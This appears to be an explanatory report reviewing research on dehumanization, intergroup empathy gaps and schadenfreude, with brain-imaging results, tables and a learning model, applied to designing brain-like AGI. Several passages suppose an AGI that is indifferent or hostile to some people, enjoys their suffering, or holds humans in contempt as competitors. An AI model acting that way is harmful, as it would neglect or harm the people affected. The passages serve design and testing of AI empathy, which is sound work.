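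The judgements were also associated with different brain activity. A region in the left inferior frontal cortex was more active the less human a participant rated the target. This happened only during humanness ratings, and the other ratings, including liking, did not explain it. Activity in a region of the posterior cingulate cortex tracked liking. In the mPFC, very close to the location Harris and Fiske reported, activity tracked similarity to oneself, not humanness. The mPFC result passed only a lenient threshold, without the usual correction for testing many places in the brain, so it supports the similarity explanation but does not settle it.

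Bruneau and colleagues suggest that the Princeton students may have overlooked the minds of people who seemed unlike them without judging those people less than human. They are also careful about inferring mental processes from brain activity in their own results. They think the frontal region may be related to social rank, since other experimenters have seen nearby activity when people judge status, but they call this interpretation tentative.

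The scans also don't test Byrnes's hypothesis directly, because the mPFC is part of the cortex and his conspecific flag belongs to the hypothalamus and brainstem. Activity in the mPFC could at best show that a viewer was mentalizing, which a person can do coldly or hardly at all while the flag is on. The scans are equally consistent with a flag that fails to switch on for a homeless man and with a flag that works normally in a viewer who then gives him no further thought.

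### Asking about a homeless person's tastes

Harris and Fiske tried to counteract the effect in a second experiment, reported in *Social groups that elicit disgust are differentially processed in mPFC* (2007). They asked participants either to estimate the age of the person in a photograph, which requires only a superficial look, or to judge what food the person would prefer. The mPFC again responded less to the groups that evoke disgust, but it responded more when participants had to consider the person's tastes and therefore think of the person as an individual.

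If a question about food can restore the response, the first experiment probably measured something closer to inattention than to a settled belief that addicts have no minds. That would be encouraging, because inattention is easier to correct. But this result has the same ambiguity as the first, because a question about preferences could engage the mPFC without making anyone care about the person. Earlier work from the same laboratory showed that the task also affects other regions. When White participants sorted faces into categories, their amygdala and insula responded to Black faces. The effect disappeared when they considered the faces as individuals.

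The evidence since then is thin. According to Bruneau and colleagues, the psychologist Anne Krendl independently replicated the reduced mPFC response in 2016, with people viewing groups such as the homeless and businessmen. *The good, the bad, and the in-between* (Delplanque and Van Overwalle, 2026) looked for a related pattern and did not find it. Delplanque and Van Overwalle scanned 30 students at a Belgian university as they read sentences about the rich, the poor, military people and welfare recipients (for whom the sentences used a derogatory Dutch word). The researchers reasoned that a region that stores information about a group should respond less when the same group comes up twice in a row. They expected this reduced response in the mPFC for every group except welfare recipients, but reported it there for none.

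That is weak evidence against Harris and Fiske. The method was different, each student read about only two of the groups, and with 15 students per version the experiment could detect only large effects. Delplanque and Van Overwalle also describe an earlier scanning study that linked groups seen as low in warmth, including those that evoke disgust, to activity in the temporoparietal junction, another region that researchers associate with thinking about other people. Low activity in the mPFC therefore need not mean low activity in the other brain regions involved in considering minds.

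### Several theories under one name

The dispute is difficult partly because researchers use "dehumanization" to mean different things. *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (Over, 2021) distinguishes the theories by what their proponents think is missing when one person sees another as less than human. Harris and Fiske think it is the other person's mind. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith means a more literal belief, that the victims have a subhuman essence beneath a human appearance. He relies mainly on historical documents, such as Nazi descriptions of Jews as rats and lice. Jacques-Philippe Leyens and colleagues studied a much milder bias they called infrahumanization, the tendency to think that members of one's own group feel complex emotions, such as guilt and remorse, more strongly than outsiders do.

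Nick Haslam's theory is about traits. He and his colleagues asked people which traits set humans apart from other species and which are characteristic of human nature. People saw civility, refinement, moral sense, rationality and maturity as setting humans apart, and emotional responsiveness, warmth, openness, agency and depth as part of human nature. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* gives politeness as an example of a trait that seems uniquely human but not part of human nature, and curiosity as an example of the reverse.

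Haslam concluded that dehumanization takes two forms. In the animalistic form, people deny others uniquely human traits and see them as coarse and childlike, like animals. In the mechanistic form, they deny others the traits of human nature and see them as cold and rigid, like machines. The effects can be slight. In one experiment with an indirect measure, participants linked artists with animal words and businesspeople with words such as "android". Byrnes's example of regarding somebody as an automaton resembles the mechanistic form, but people who see businesspeople as a little robotic presumably still wince when one is injured.

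Scores on the Ascent scale correlate only weakly with subtler measures of dehumanization, and much more strongly (about .5 to .6) with dislike. The term "dehumanization" may therefore cover more than one process, and some of what researchers have measured under it may be ordinary prejudice.

### Over's objections, and the replies

Over, a psychologist at the University of York, thinks that ordinary prejudice explains most apparent dehumanization. She points out that propaganda which calls people vermin usually also calls them criminals and traitors, often in the same piece. Hermann Esser's 1939 tract *The Jewish World Plague* describes Jews as parasites and worms, but also as swindlers and thieves. Only humans can be swindlers or thieves, so Esser must have regarded his targets as human at some level. People also compare their own side with animals. American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake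 on a flag to represent themselves, and sports teams call themselves bulls or lions. In Over's view, propagandists use animal names because they combine several insults in one word. "Louse", unlike "enemy", suggests that the target is dirty and low in status as well as threatening.

Over makes a similar objection to Harris and Fiske. People who despise drug addicts commonly call them greedy and lacking in self-control, which are both complaints about addicts' minds. But she acknowledges some evidence on the other side, since people use fewer words for mental states when they describe a day in the life of someone from one of these groups. Perhaps both are right, and people think less often about addicts' minds and think badly of them when they do.

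Over argues that Haslam's lists of human traits are too flattering. Spite, jealousy and disloyalty are as human as civility, and people readily attribute them to outsiders. If the lists contain mostly virtues, a respondent who merely prefers their own group will seem to deny the other group's humanity.

Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021) tested this criticism in *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*. They first asked 30 people to rate how far each of 60 traits applied to humans rather than to other species, on a scale from −50 to +50. "Corrupt" scored 39.0 and "cultured" 38.3. The answers depended on the comparison, and when the same people compared humans with angels, they rated selfishness as the most human trait.

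Enock and colleagues then chose ten desirable and ten undesirable traits that the raters considered equally human. In late 2019 they asked 130 people in Britain how typical these traits were of supporters and opponents of leaving the European Union. If people dehumanize their opponents, they should rate them lower on both sets. Participants rated their opponents lower on the desirable traits and higher on the undesirable ones, and the overall ratings of the two sides did not differ reliably. The researchers ran seven experiments in all and found the same pattern for political opponents, immigrants and criminals.

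The 130 participants also filled in the Ascent scale, on which they did rate their opponents as less evolved (an effect of 0.70 standard deviations, against 1.77 for simple preference). This complicates the conclusion, because the two measures gave different results for the same people. Either the Ascent scale partly measures contempt, or it measures something that the trait ratings don't capture.

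Defenders of the idea replied quickly. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, called Over's target an "unrecognizable straw man". They objected that no psychological theory holds that people deny others' humanity outright, rather than granting them somewhat less of it. They also argued that spite and disloyalty are ways of evaluating humans and should not count as human traits. Enock's raters evidently disagreed, since they scored "corrupt" and "cultured" almost equally. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, accepted several of Over's points but thought she was mostly attacking an exaggerated version of the research.

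Over responded in *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, complaining that the theory had become too accommodating. Its defenders said that people sometimes dehumanize some out-groups, their own group or even themselves, and that dehumanization only sometimes leads to harm. She asked them to specify a result that would count against them and suggested some tests. Researchers could, for example, count both the descriptions that fit only humans and the comparisons with animals in Nazi propaganda and Rwandan radio broadcasts. Nobody had yet counted both systematically, so neither side could say which was more common.

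Jeroen Vaes reused Enock's materials in *Dehumanization after all* and defended the trait-based theory. But in a doctoral thesis covering 11 studies and 1,748 participants, Brennan found no evidence that people deny outsiders human traits or emotions, and found that harm was associated with attributing undesirable traits to the victim. Kteily and Landry (2022), in *Dehumanization*, maintain that people still openly liken certain groups to animals and that this matters for hostility between groups. On present evidence, the claim that people quietly deny outsiders human traits looks weak, since preference for one's own side explains most of the data. The Ascent scale results are harder to dismiss, because the scores predict hostility even after accounting for dislike.

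### Indifference and hostility

The dispute raises the practical question of whether people come to harm because others see no mind in them or because others see a bad one. Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham addressed this in 2017 by separating two kinds of violence. Instrumental violence is a means to something else, such as money, and the victim's suffering is a side effect. Moral violence is violence that the perpetrator thinks the victim deserves. The researchers concluded that dehumanization increases instrumental violence but not moral violence.

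Over describes two of their findings. The more participants doubted that sweatshop labourers could make plans or feel love and pain, the more willing they were to endorse sweatshop labour. But when participants reflected on the mental states of somebody who seemed to deserve punishment, they became more willing to see that person harmed. The sweatshop result is a correlation, so people who already approve of cheap labour may find it convenient to doubt the labourers' feelings. Still, the difference makes sense, because a factory owner can profit from workers without thinking about their minds, whereas nobody can take revenge on a being that has no intentions and cannot suffer.

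The philosopher Kate Manne makes the same point, according to The Hedgehog Review's *Who Do We Think We Are?* (2021). She thinks dehumanization theory overstates how much recognising others as human disposes people to treat them well. Torturers humiliate their victims and make them watch their companions die. Nobody does that to rats, because the cruelty depends on the victim understanding what is happening.

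Byrnes's circuit also distinguishes these cases, producing indifference to somebody who doesn't register as a person and hostility towards somebody who registers as an enemy. Only hostility requires the observer to notice the victim's feelings.

A remedy for one problem can therefore aggravate the other. Suppose a designer finds an AGI indifferent to some group and improves its detector so that the conspecific flag now comes on. If the AGI treats the group's members as friends, their suffering becomes unpleasant to it, as the designer intended. But if it treats them as enemies, it will now enjoy suffering that it previously didn't care about. Over similarly warns that campaigns encouraging a majority to reflect on a group's humanity could backfire if they draw attention to the spite and cunning that the majority already attributes to that group.

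The Princeton scans contain a hint of the same thing. Harris and Fiske describe warmth as a friend-or-foe judgement, roughly comparable to Byrnes's parameter. The envied groups were low in warmth but produced the strongest mPFC response of all. If mPFC activity reflects thinking about other people's minds, the students were thinking hard about people they resented. The homeless and the addicts were also low in warmth, but seemed too powerless to be worth much thought.

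According to Fiske and colleagues, people see a group as competent if it has high status and as cold if they compete with it. A very capable AGI that judged humans this way would presumably rate them low in competence. It would then pity them, or feel something closer to disgust if it saw them as competitors for something it wanted. An AGI need not judge groups as people do, and its designers may be able to prevent it from doing so. Low standing also need not be dangerous by itself. Over notes that people cherish babies and pets without thinking them capable of mature reasoning, and Bruneau's participants rated puppies low in humanness but liked them about as much as they liked Americans.

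The two failures would also need different tests. An AGI that could accurately say what a person was feeling would show that it was not overlooking that person's mind. A hostile AGI could pass the same test, so the designers would also need to find out whether it found the person's pain unpleasant.

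## Pain seen in one's own group and in others

People may react less to the pain of a stranger of another race than to that of a stranger of their own, even though hardly anyone doubts that both can feel pain. Psychologists call this an intergroup empathy gap. It is a milder failure than the one Harris and Fiske suspected in people looking at drug addicts. In Byrnes's circuit, it would correspond to the reduced penalty for an unimportant person.

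Many of the experiments follow a design that Xu and colleagues used in 2009. They scanned 33 Chinese and Caucasian volunteers watching short videos of Chinese and Caucasian faces. In each video, either a syringe needle or a cotton bud touched the person's cheek. The person kept a neutral expression, so the needle was the only sign of pain. Xu and colleagues then compared the responses to the needle and the cotton bud. *Racial Bias in Neural Empathic Responses to Pain* (Contreras-Huerta, Baker and colleagues, 2013) reports that the response to pain was weaker for faces of the other race in the left insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. The anterior cingulate cortex, like the anterior insula, responds to one's own pain and to other people's.

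People may react less to pain in another group because they have learned to think badly of that group, or because they are less used to how its members' bodies look. The difference matters to a designer because an AI could acquire the second kind of gap without any prejudice, if its training included fewer people from one group.

### Violet hands

Avenanti, Sirigu and Aglioti (2010), in *Racial bias reduces empathic sensorimotor resonance with other-race pain*, tried to separate these explanations by showing Black and White participants needles entering Black, White and violet hands. Violet hands belong to no race and are the least familiar, so they should evoke the weakest reaction if unfamiliarity causes the gap.

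Avenanti and colleagues used transcranial magnetic stimulation, which makes a muscle twitch by sending a magnetic pulse through the scalp. When people watch a needle enter a muscle in someone else's hand, the same muscle in their own hand usually responds less to the pulse. Participants of both races showed this reaction to hands of their own race and to violet hands, but not to hands of the other race. The gap was larger in those with a stronger implicit bias, meaning that they more readily associated good things with their own race than with the other. They expressed no such preference openly.

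Avenanti took this to mean that empathy is the default and that racial bias disrupts it later, according to National Geographic's *Racial bias weakens our ability to feel someone else's pain*. This claim is narrower than Millidge's theory that empathy arises by itself in any learning brain. The participants were adults with years of social experience, so their reaction to the violet hands shows only that a victim doesn't have to look familiar to trigger it.

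*Their pain is not Our pain* (2013), by Azevedo, Macaluso and a team that again included Avenanti and Aglioti, reported a different result. The team scanned 14 White Italians and 13 Black Africans who had lived in Italy for an average of seven and a half years. They made the violet hands by recolouring hands of the other race, so a White participant saw a Black model's hand turned violet. They reasoned that violet hands should evoke more empathy than hands of the other race if learned racial attitudes alone explained the gap, and less if familiarity explained it.

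The left anterior insula responded more to own-race pain than to other-race pain or pain in violet hands. The anterior cingulate responded about equally to pain in the two human races and less to pain in violet hands. The participants' pupils, which widen with emotional arousal, widened most for own-race pain, less for other-race pain and least for violet hands. Unfamiliarity therefore seemed to matter, but so did implicit bias, which predicted the difference between the left insula's responses to own-race and other-race pain (a correlation of 0.58). Bias still predicted this difference when Azevedo and colleagues controlled for how familiar and similar the hands had seemed, whereas familiarity and similarity no longer predicted anything reliably.

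The easiest way to reconcile the two experiments is by their measures, since magnetic stimulation detects a reaction in the motor system, while the responses of the insula and the pupils are closer to emotional arousal. This doesn't fully explain the results, because Azevedo and colleagues found that motor and sensory areas responded much the same to everybody's pain, and given Avenanti's result, one would expect a difference there. They also found no reliable difference between violet and other-race hands in either direction when they searched the whole brain. The reduced cingulate response appeared only when they looked at regions chosen in advance.

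Unfamiliarity probably explains only part of the gap. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues describe a study by Emile Bruneau and others that supports this. Arab and Israeli participants felt less compassion for each other's suffering, but not for the suffering of South Americans, who were equally outsiders. If unfamiliarity and hostility both contribute, showing an AI a wider range of people would address only the unfamiliarity, and might strengthen the hostility if the new material contained hostile opinions about those people.

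### The pooled evidence

Experiments with 20 or 30 participants often turn up differences by chance, so several teams have pooled results from many experiments. *The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition* (Merritt, MacCormack and colleagues, 2021) combined 50 studies, with 116 contrasts between in-group and out-group members, across empathy and many other tasks, such as recognising emotions. *Neural basis of in-group bias and prejudices* (Saarinen, Jääskeläinen and colleagues, 2021) covered 87 datasets with 2,328 people. *The functional brain networks of intergroup empathy bias* (Sun, Zhou and Jiang, 2025) covered only empathy, with 19 studies, 14 of them about race.

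This kind of pooled analysis collects the brain locations where each study reported a difference and tests which ones recur more often than chance would predict. The table lists the results relevant to empathy. The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex is the upper part of the mPFC.

| Analysis | What it pooled | More active for the in-group | More active for the out-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merritt and colleagues | All tasks, all kinds of group | Both anterior insulae, dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | Right anterior insula |
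| Merritt and colleagues | All tasks, racial groups | None | Right anterior insula, an area near the middle cingulate |
| Merritt and colleagues | Empathy, all kinds of group | Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | Lateral frontal areas |
| Merritt and colleagues | Empathy, racial groups | Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, right anterior insula, claustrum | A lateral frontal area |
| Saarinen and colleagues (2021) | Empathy, all kinds of group | Middle cingulate, left insula, some areas further back | None |
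| Sun and colleagues | Empathy, all kinds of group | Left insula and its surroundings, medial frontal gyrus | Not tested |

The results in the empathy rows are fairly consistent. People show a stronger response to the suffering of their own group near the midline at the front of the brain, and usually in the insula too. The analyses share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Sun's 19 studies include those by Azevedo, Contreras-Huerta and Xu, and none scanned more than 40 people. Sun and colleagues also pooled only contrasts in which the response to the in-group exceeded the response to the out-group, so their method could not have found the opposite.

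The results for all tasks combined are harder to explain simply in terms of empathy. The right anterior insula was more consistently active for out-group members than for in-group members, and no region was consistently more active for people of one's own race. Merritt and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar people may draw more attention, since the insula also responds to salient events. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with their finding that, in empathy tasks, the right insula is more consistently active for the racial in-group.

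*Ethnicity, minority status, and inter-group bias* (Saarinen, Keltikangas-Järvinen and Ravaja, 2023) analyzed ethnic majorities and minorities separately. In 39 datasets, majority members responded differently to majority and minority faces in several brain regions. In 11 datasets, with 246 people, minority members showed no reliable difference in any region.

Social position is only one possible explanation for this result. The minority sample was about a quarter the size of the majority sample, so the analysis could more easily have missed a real difference. Most of the minority participants had only recently immigrated, and the datasets included any task that showed faces, even if it was unrelated to empathy. Azevedo's Black participants, a minority in Italy, did show the gap in the left insula, though their experiment used hands, which the later analysis excluded.

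### Teams and contact

Race might matter only because it is one way of telling "us" from "them". Contreras-Huerta and colleagues tested this by assigning each of 20 Caucasian Australians to a new, mixed-race team. The participants filled in a questionnaire about their moral attitudes, and the researchers told them they would join a team of like-minded people but assigned them at random. Each team had two Caucasian and two Chinese members besides the participant.

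The participants learned the teams almost perfectly and came to prefer their own. After seeing a teammate's face, they classified pleasant words faster than unpleasant ones (849 versus 969 milliseconds), and after seeing a face from the other team, they classified unpleasant words faster. The race of the face did not reliably change this pattern. But in the scanner, the left anterior insula responded more to the pain of Caucasian faces, and the researchers found no effect of team, even with a lenient statistical threshold.

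People can warm to someone in one respect without reacting more to that person's pain. Testers who check only whether an AI associates a group with pleasant words could therefore wrongly conclude that it reacts more to that group's pain.

Contreras-Huerta and colleagues think timing may explain their result. The brain begins to distinguish faces by race within about 120 milliseconds, whereas their participants had to recognise an individual and then remember which team that person was on. Sheng and Han (2012) had earlier dressed their teams in T-shirts of different colours, so membership was visible at a glance. In Chinese participants, they recorded a stronger electrical brain response to pain in Chinese faces than in White ones. This racial difference disappeared for teammates but remained for members of the other team. *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography*, a review,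 reports that Sheng and Han also increased the response to other-race pain by having participants attend to what the person was feeling. Harris and Fiske's question about a homeless person's taste in food seems to have worked similarly.

The T-shirts may not be the whole explanation, because the faces in Sheng and Han's study showed pain, while those in Contreras-Huerta's stayed neutral. Finding out how much a visible badge contributes would require an experiment that varied only the clothing.

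Shen, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Racial Bias in Neural Response for Pain Is Modulated by Minimal Group*, looked for a team effect with a more sensitive analysis of a few brain regions. They put 29 Chinese students into a red or a green team, each with Chinese and Western members. The anterior cingulate responded more to Chinese faces, and the right anterior insula responded more to teammates. The title's claim that team membership modulates racial bias goes beyond these findings. It rests on correlations between the two regions, and sharing a team did not reliably shrink the difference between responses to Chinese and Western faces. Both regions also showed their preference when a cotton bud only touched the face, so neither effect was specific to pain.

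The pooled evidence for an effect of arbitrary groups is also weak. Across all tasks, Saarinen and colleagues (2021) found a single small cluster in the cingulate where people responded more to their own arbitrary group. Ethnic, national and political groups each produced differences in more parts of the brain. Telling people they are on the same side evidently affects their responses, but much less than belonging to a group they have lived with.

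Contact over weeks or months may do more. A 2015 study by Cao and colleagues, included in Sun's list, found that racial bias in the response to pain was weaker in people with more other-race contact. PsyPost's *Brain imaging study suggests that interactions with other cultures can reverse racial ingroup biases* describes students who had spent between 6 and 36 weeks in China. They responded more to pain in Asian faces than in White ones, although Asians were the out-group for them, and they were also better at telling whether an Asian face was in pain. This is only one study, and students who go to live in China may already be better disposed towards Chinese people, but the result is hard to explain if the bias is an innate response to race.

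Han, who co-authored several of these experiments, likewise concludes in the 2018 review *Neurocognitive Basis of Racial Ingroup Bias in Empathy* that the bias occurs in multiple ethnic groups and depends on people's social surroundings. The speed with which the brain registers race doesn't contradict this, because learned reactions can also be fast, as with the short-term predictors in Byrnes's circuit.

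If the same applied to a brain-like AGI, its sympathies would shift towards whoever it dealt with most. Designers might train it to respond equally to everyone, then find that it no longer did after a year of work for one company or country. Because such a system keeps learning, they would have to keep checking its responses or design the reward function so that familiarity didn't affect how strongly it responded.

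### The size of the gap, and whether it affects helping

The pooled analyses show where differences recur, but they don't measure how much sympathy differs. Participants' own ratings suggest the gap is modest. Azevedo's participants rated the needle as equally painful whatever the colour of the hand. Contreras-Huerta's participants rated it very slightly more painful for their own race and for their own team, but neither difference was reliable. Shen's students rated the needle about 0.2 points more painful for Chinese faces than for Western ones on a five-point scale.

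Those ratings also bring out a problem with the usual method. Most researchers take the response to the needle minus the response to the cotton bud as their measure of empathy. Shen and colleagues point out that this number can fall because the response to pain is weaker or because the response to the harmless touch is stronger, and only the first is a lack of empathy. Their own participants' average ratings, rounded, show how much this can matter:

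| Faces | Needle | Cotton bud | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.85 | 0.8 | 2.05 |
| Western | 2.65 | 0.4 | 2.25 |

The students rated both kinds of touch as more painful for Chinese faces, but the difference between the two ratings was larger for Western faces. That difference alone would suggest that the students were more sensitive to Westerners' pain. Brain responses may not follow the ratings, but when researchers report only the difference between two responses, readers can't tell which one changed.

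Some of the gap may arise when people recognize pain, before they feel anything about it. In a 2019 experiment described in the review of electrical recordings, Li and Han blended painful detail into images of faces. Participants needed less of it to see pain in a face of their own race. In Byrnes's circuit, this would be an error in estimating how the other person feels, not a lack of concern. Ratings for needles may differ so little because a needle in a cheek is hard to misread. An AI that judged people's feelings from their faces or voices could make the same error, and better recognition software would then help more than any change to the reward.

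The evidence on helping is mostly correlational. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues cite a study by Mathur and colleagues (2010) in which people with a larger racial difference in mPFC activity also reported more willingness to help their own race than the other. They cite a similar link with actual helping among football fans. Merritt and colleagues state that their pooled results provide no evidence that the brain activity changes behavior.

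Finding no difference between groups in brain scans doesn't prove that people treat those groups fairly. Saarinen and colleagues (2021) found no consistent difference in tasks that involved moral decisions, such as whether to reward or punish somebody. They had few datasets, and they note that American courts have nonetheless been more likely to sentence Black defendants harshly than White ones. They suggest that such discrimination may come from group dynamics or social norms, which are largely missing when a person lies alone in a scanner. An AI's designers could face the same problem. Even if they could measure its response to each person's pain directly, they would still have to check whom it helped first when it couldn't help everyone at once.

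## Rival sports fans: when another's pain becomes rewarding

In the experiments on race, an outsider's pain merely had less effect. Between rivals, the reaction can reverse, so that one person's pain gives another pleasure. Psychologists call this schadenfreude, and Byrnes attributes it to a negative friend–enemy parameter. Sports fans are convenient subjects for studying it because they dislike their rivals, will say so to a researcher, and mostly have no other quarrel with them.

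### Shocks for football fans

In *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences in costly helping* (2010), Hein, Silani and colleagues scanned football fans while they watched a fellow fan and a fan of a rival team receive painful and mild shocks to the hand. The participants also received both kinds of shock. In a second session, they could spare the other fan half of his pain by taking it on themselves.

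The anterior insula responded more strongly to a fellow fan's pain than to a rival's. According to *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias* (Molenberghs and Louis, 2018), participants with a stronger insula response to other people's pain helped more overall. Those with a stronger response to the fellow fan's pain than to the rival's also favoured the fellow fan when deciding whom to help.

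*The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy*, another account of the experiment, reports that a rival's pain produced more activity in participants' right ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards. Activity in one part of it, the nucleus accumbens, predicted that a participant would refuse to help the rival. Refusal was therefore associated with activity in this region as well as a weak response in the insula.

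The behaviour was milder than the scans might suggest. Big Think reports that 16 men in Zurich made 144 decisions and helped fellow fans somewhat more often than rivals. They could also choose to watch the other fan suffer, but did so only nine times. The ventral striatum is active when people want something as well as when they enjoy it, so inferring pleasure from its activity is as risky as inferring dehumanization from low mPFC activity.

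### Red Sox and Yankees

In *Us Versus Them* (2011), Cikara, Botvinick and Fiske looked for the same response in baseball fans. They scanned 11 fans of the Boston Red Sox and 7 of the New York Yankees, all of whom loved their own team and scored near the top of a ten-point scale of hatred for the other. During the scan, the fans watched simple animations of plays. Some showed the two rivals against each other, some showed the hated team failing against the Baltimore Orioles, and others, for comparison, showed the Orioles against the Toronto Blue Jays.

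Good news, either a success for the fan's own team or a failure for the rival, activated the ventral striatum. Bad news activated the anterior cingulate and the right insula, although nobody in the animations was in pain. Fans also enjoyed watching the rival fail against the Orioles more than watching the neutral plays.

The researchers treat the Orioles plays as pure schadenfreude because the fan's own team takes no part in them. But all these teams play in the same division, so a Yankees loss to the Orioles helps the Red Sox in the standings. The researchers stressed that no single play decided a game or a league position. Still, a fan who has followed the standings for years may have learned to enjoy such plays because a rival's losses help the fan's own team. A learning system could acquire this pleasure without any innate setting for enemies.

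About two weeks later, the fans rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to do unpleasant things to a fan of the rival team or of the Orioles. Heckling scored 7.50 for rivals and 5.22 for Orioles fans, while hitting scored 1.83 and 1.28. Fans with a stronger response in the ventral striatum reported being more willing to harm rivals in particular, with a correlation of 0.44.

That correlation is weak evidence that people who enjoy a rival's failure want to hurt the rival's supporters. With 18 fans, it reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only on a one-sided test. The researchers also averaged the brain's responses to the rival's failures with its responses to the favoured team's successes, so the correlation may partly reflect how much people loved their own team. The fans' own ratings of pleasure had a correlation of 0.37 with willingness to harm, which is practically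 the same as the scans' correlation in a sample this small, although the researchers concluded that the scans were the better predictor.

### Teams with no history

Real rivals have a history, so these two experiments can't show whether competition itself causes the pleasure. *Their pain gives us pleasure* (Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues, 2014) therefore used two invented teams, the Eagles and the Rattlers, and randomly assigned American online workers to them after a sham personality test. Some participants learned that only the first team to solve 100 problems would win extra money. Others learned that each team could win by solving 100, and a third group learned that both would win if they solved 200 together.

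The participants then read about small events, unrelated to the contest, in the lives of players on both teams, such as winning a free meal or sitting in gum on a park bench. They rated how bad and how good each event made them feel, on separate scales. The table shows how much their responses to the two teams differed, in standardised units (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically reliable.

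| Relation between the teams | Less sympathy for the other team's bad luck | Less shared pleasure in its good luck | More pleasure in its bad luck | More displeasure at its good luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Independent | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.06* |
| Cooperating | 0.12* | 0.20 | 0.11* | 0.03* |

Competition roughly doubled the gaps in sympathy and schadenfreude found between independent teams. Some of the gap between independent teams may have arisen because people tend to expect groups to compete. The researchers excluded 74 people for misdescribing how the teams were related, and almost all of them had said the teams were competing when they weren't. The exclusions were sensible, but they probably made the two noncompetitive arrangements look more peaceful.

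In a separate check, 57 competing participants rated how each event made the player feel, instead of how they felt themselves, and showed no bias. They understood a rival's disappointment as well as a teammate's, so competition seems to have changed how they reacted to the player's feelings but not how well they understood them.

It's less clear that competition turned sympathy into its opposite. On a scale from 0 to 1, competitors' average rating for how bad a rival's misfortune felt stayed above 0.4, and their average rating for how good it felt stayed below 0.4, so the typical competitor was apparently still more sorry than pleased. Cikara and colleagues describe the emotion as ambivalent, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which a person can't be treated as friend and enemy at once. But a single pair of ratings after each story can't show whether people felt bad and good at the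 same time or, as Byrnes would expect, switched quickly between the two.

Another 48 people competed and also read about players who belonged to neither team. They felt as much empathy for these outsiders as for their own teammates, but less for rivals, whose bad luck also pleased them more. The gap therefore came from ill will towards rivals, not from special affection for teammates. When groups are not in conflict, favouritism usually explains more of the gap than hostility does, according to Cikara (2015). Anyone testing an AI would need a similar neutral group, because comparing its responses to its own users and to their competitors would not show whether it favoured the users or was hostile to the competitors.

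Other experiments have found similar effects. Molenberghs and Louis describe one in which students showed a weaker brain response to the pain of students from another university only if that university competed with their own. *(Not) part of the team* (2023), a South African study that also used assigned teams, reports more schadenfreude at the other team's physical pain and emotional distress, so the effect isn't limited to minor mishaps like gum on a bench. Both this study and the Eagles and Rattlers study relied on what people said they felt, but in Contreras-Huerta's brain-scanning study, assigned teams made no difference to the response to pain.

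### How long an enemy stays an enemy

If people enjoy a rival's bad luck because rivals are a threat, winning should restore some sympathy. Cikara and colleagues tested this by telling participants, halfway through the stories, that their team had pulled ahead or had won outright. Neither message reduced the gap between how participants felt about their own team and the other. Even after a win, they felt less sympathy for the losers and took more pleasure in the losers' misfortunes. The samples were small (45 and 49 people). The winners also had only minutes to get used to their victory, so their hostility may have faded later.

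A diagram that supposedly showed the players' social network had more effect. Another 72 competitors saw each player as a coloured dot, with the two teams either in separate clusters or mixed together. Mixing the teams cut the gap in sympathy for bad luck from 0.90 to 0.43 and the gap in schadenfreude from 0.64 to 0.35. Displeasure at the rivals' good luck did not shrink (0.33 with separate clusters and 0.42 with mixed teams).

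Help from an outsider can also change how people respond to the outsider's group. Hein, Engelmann and colleagues (2016), in *How learning shapes the empathic brain*, studied Swiss men and people of Balkan descent, a large minority whose presence in Switzerland many people portray as a problem. Each participant expected painful shocks, and another man could give up five francs to spare him. This man had a typical Balkan name for 20 participants and a typical Swiss name for 18, and in both cases he paid in 15 of the 20 rounds.

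Before the helping rounds, the left anterior insula responded more to a Swiss man's pain than to a Balkan man's. Afterwards, the response to a Balkan man's pain had risen among participants with a Balkan helper, while participants with a Swiss helper showed no reliable change. The second test used different men, so the effect extended to others in the helper's group.

The researchers explain this by prediction error, the difference between what somebody expects and what happens. In their model, a participant's opinion of the helper changes after each round according to

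$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(\lambda_t - V_t)$$

where $V_t$ is how well he expects the helper to behave in round $t$, $\lambda_t$ is 54 if the helper pays and 6 if he refuses, and $\alpha$, the learning rate, is 0.3. Suppose one participant starts with a low opinion of his helper (25) and another with a higher one (40). The first helpful act adds 8.7 points for the first participant and only 4.2 for the second, and a second helpful act adds 6.1 and 2.9. Unexpected kindness teaches more, and the earliest acts teach most. Disappointment works the same way in reverse. If the helper refuses in the first round, he loses 5.7 points with the participant who expected little and 10.2 with the one who expected more.

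Hein and colleagues conclude that two good experiences are enough to raise empathy. This goes beyond their evidence, because every participant with a Balkan helper had 15 good experiences before the second test. They found that the strength of the brain's learning signal on the first one or two occasions predicted how much the response had changed by the end. They also say the signal from the first five rounds explains 62.5 per cent of the variation between participants, but the standardised coefficient they report, 0.63, implies about 39 per cent.

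The experiment included no later test of whether the change lasted. It also did not begin with enemies in Byrnes's sense, since the Swiss men responded weakly to Balkan pain but nothing in the results suggests that they had enjoyed it. It therefore remains uncertain whether a few kind acts could undo real hostility.

Sympathy can also fall through learning. *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that people's empathy for pain rose after they watched more empathic people and fell after they watched less empathic ones. The empathy of an AI that keeps learning could therefore depend both on how the people around it treat it and on how they treat each other.

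### Sparing an enemy in Afghanistan

The Afghan survey that one of Byrnes's readers cited against the circuit was part of the People on War project of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC commissioned the survey of 995 Afghans in July 1999, after twenty years of fighting. Its *Country report Afghanistan* (1999) confirms that 65 per cent would save a surrendering enemy who had killed somebody close to them and that 31 per cent would not. For a wounded enemy, the figures were 63 and 33 per cent. The margin of error was 4.5 points.

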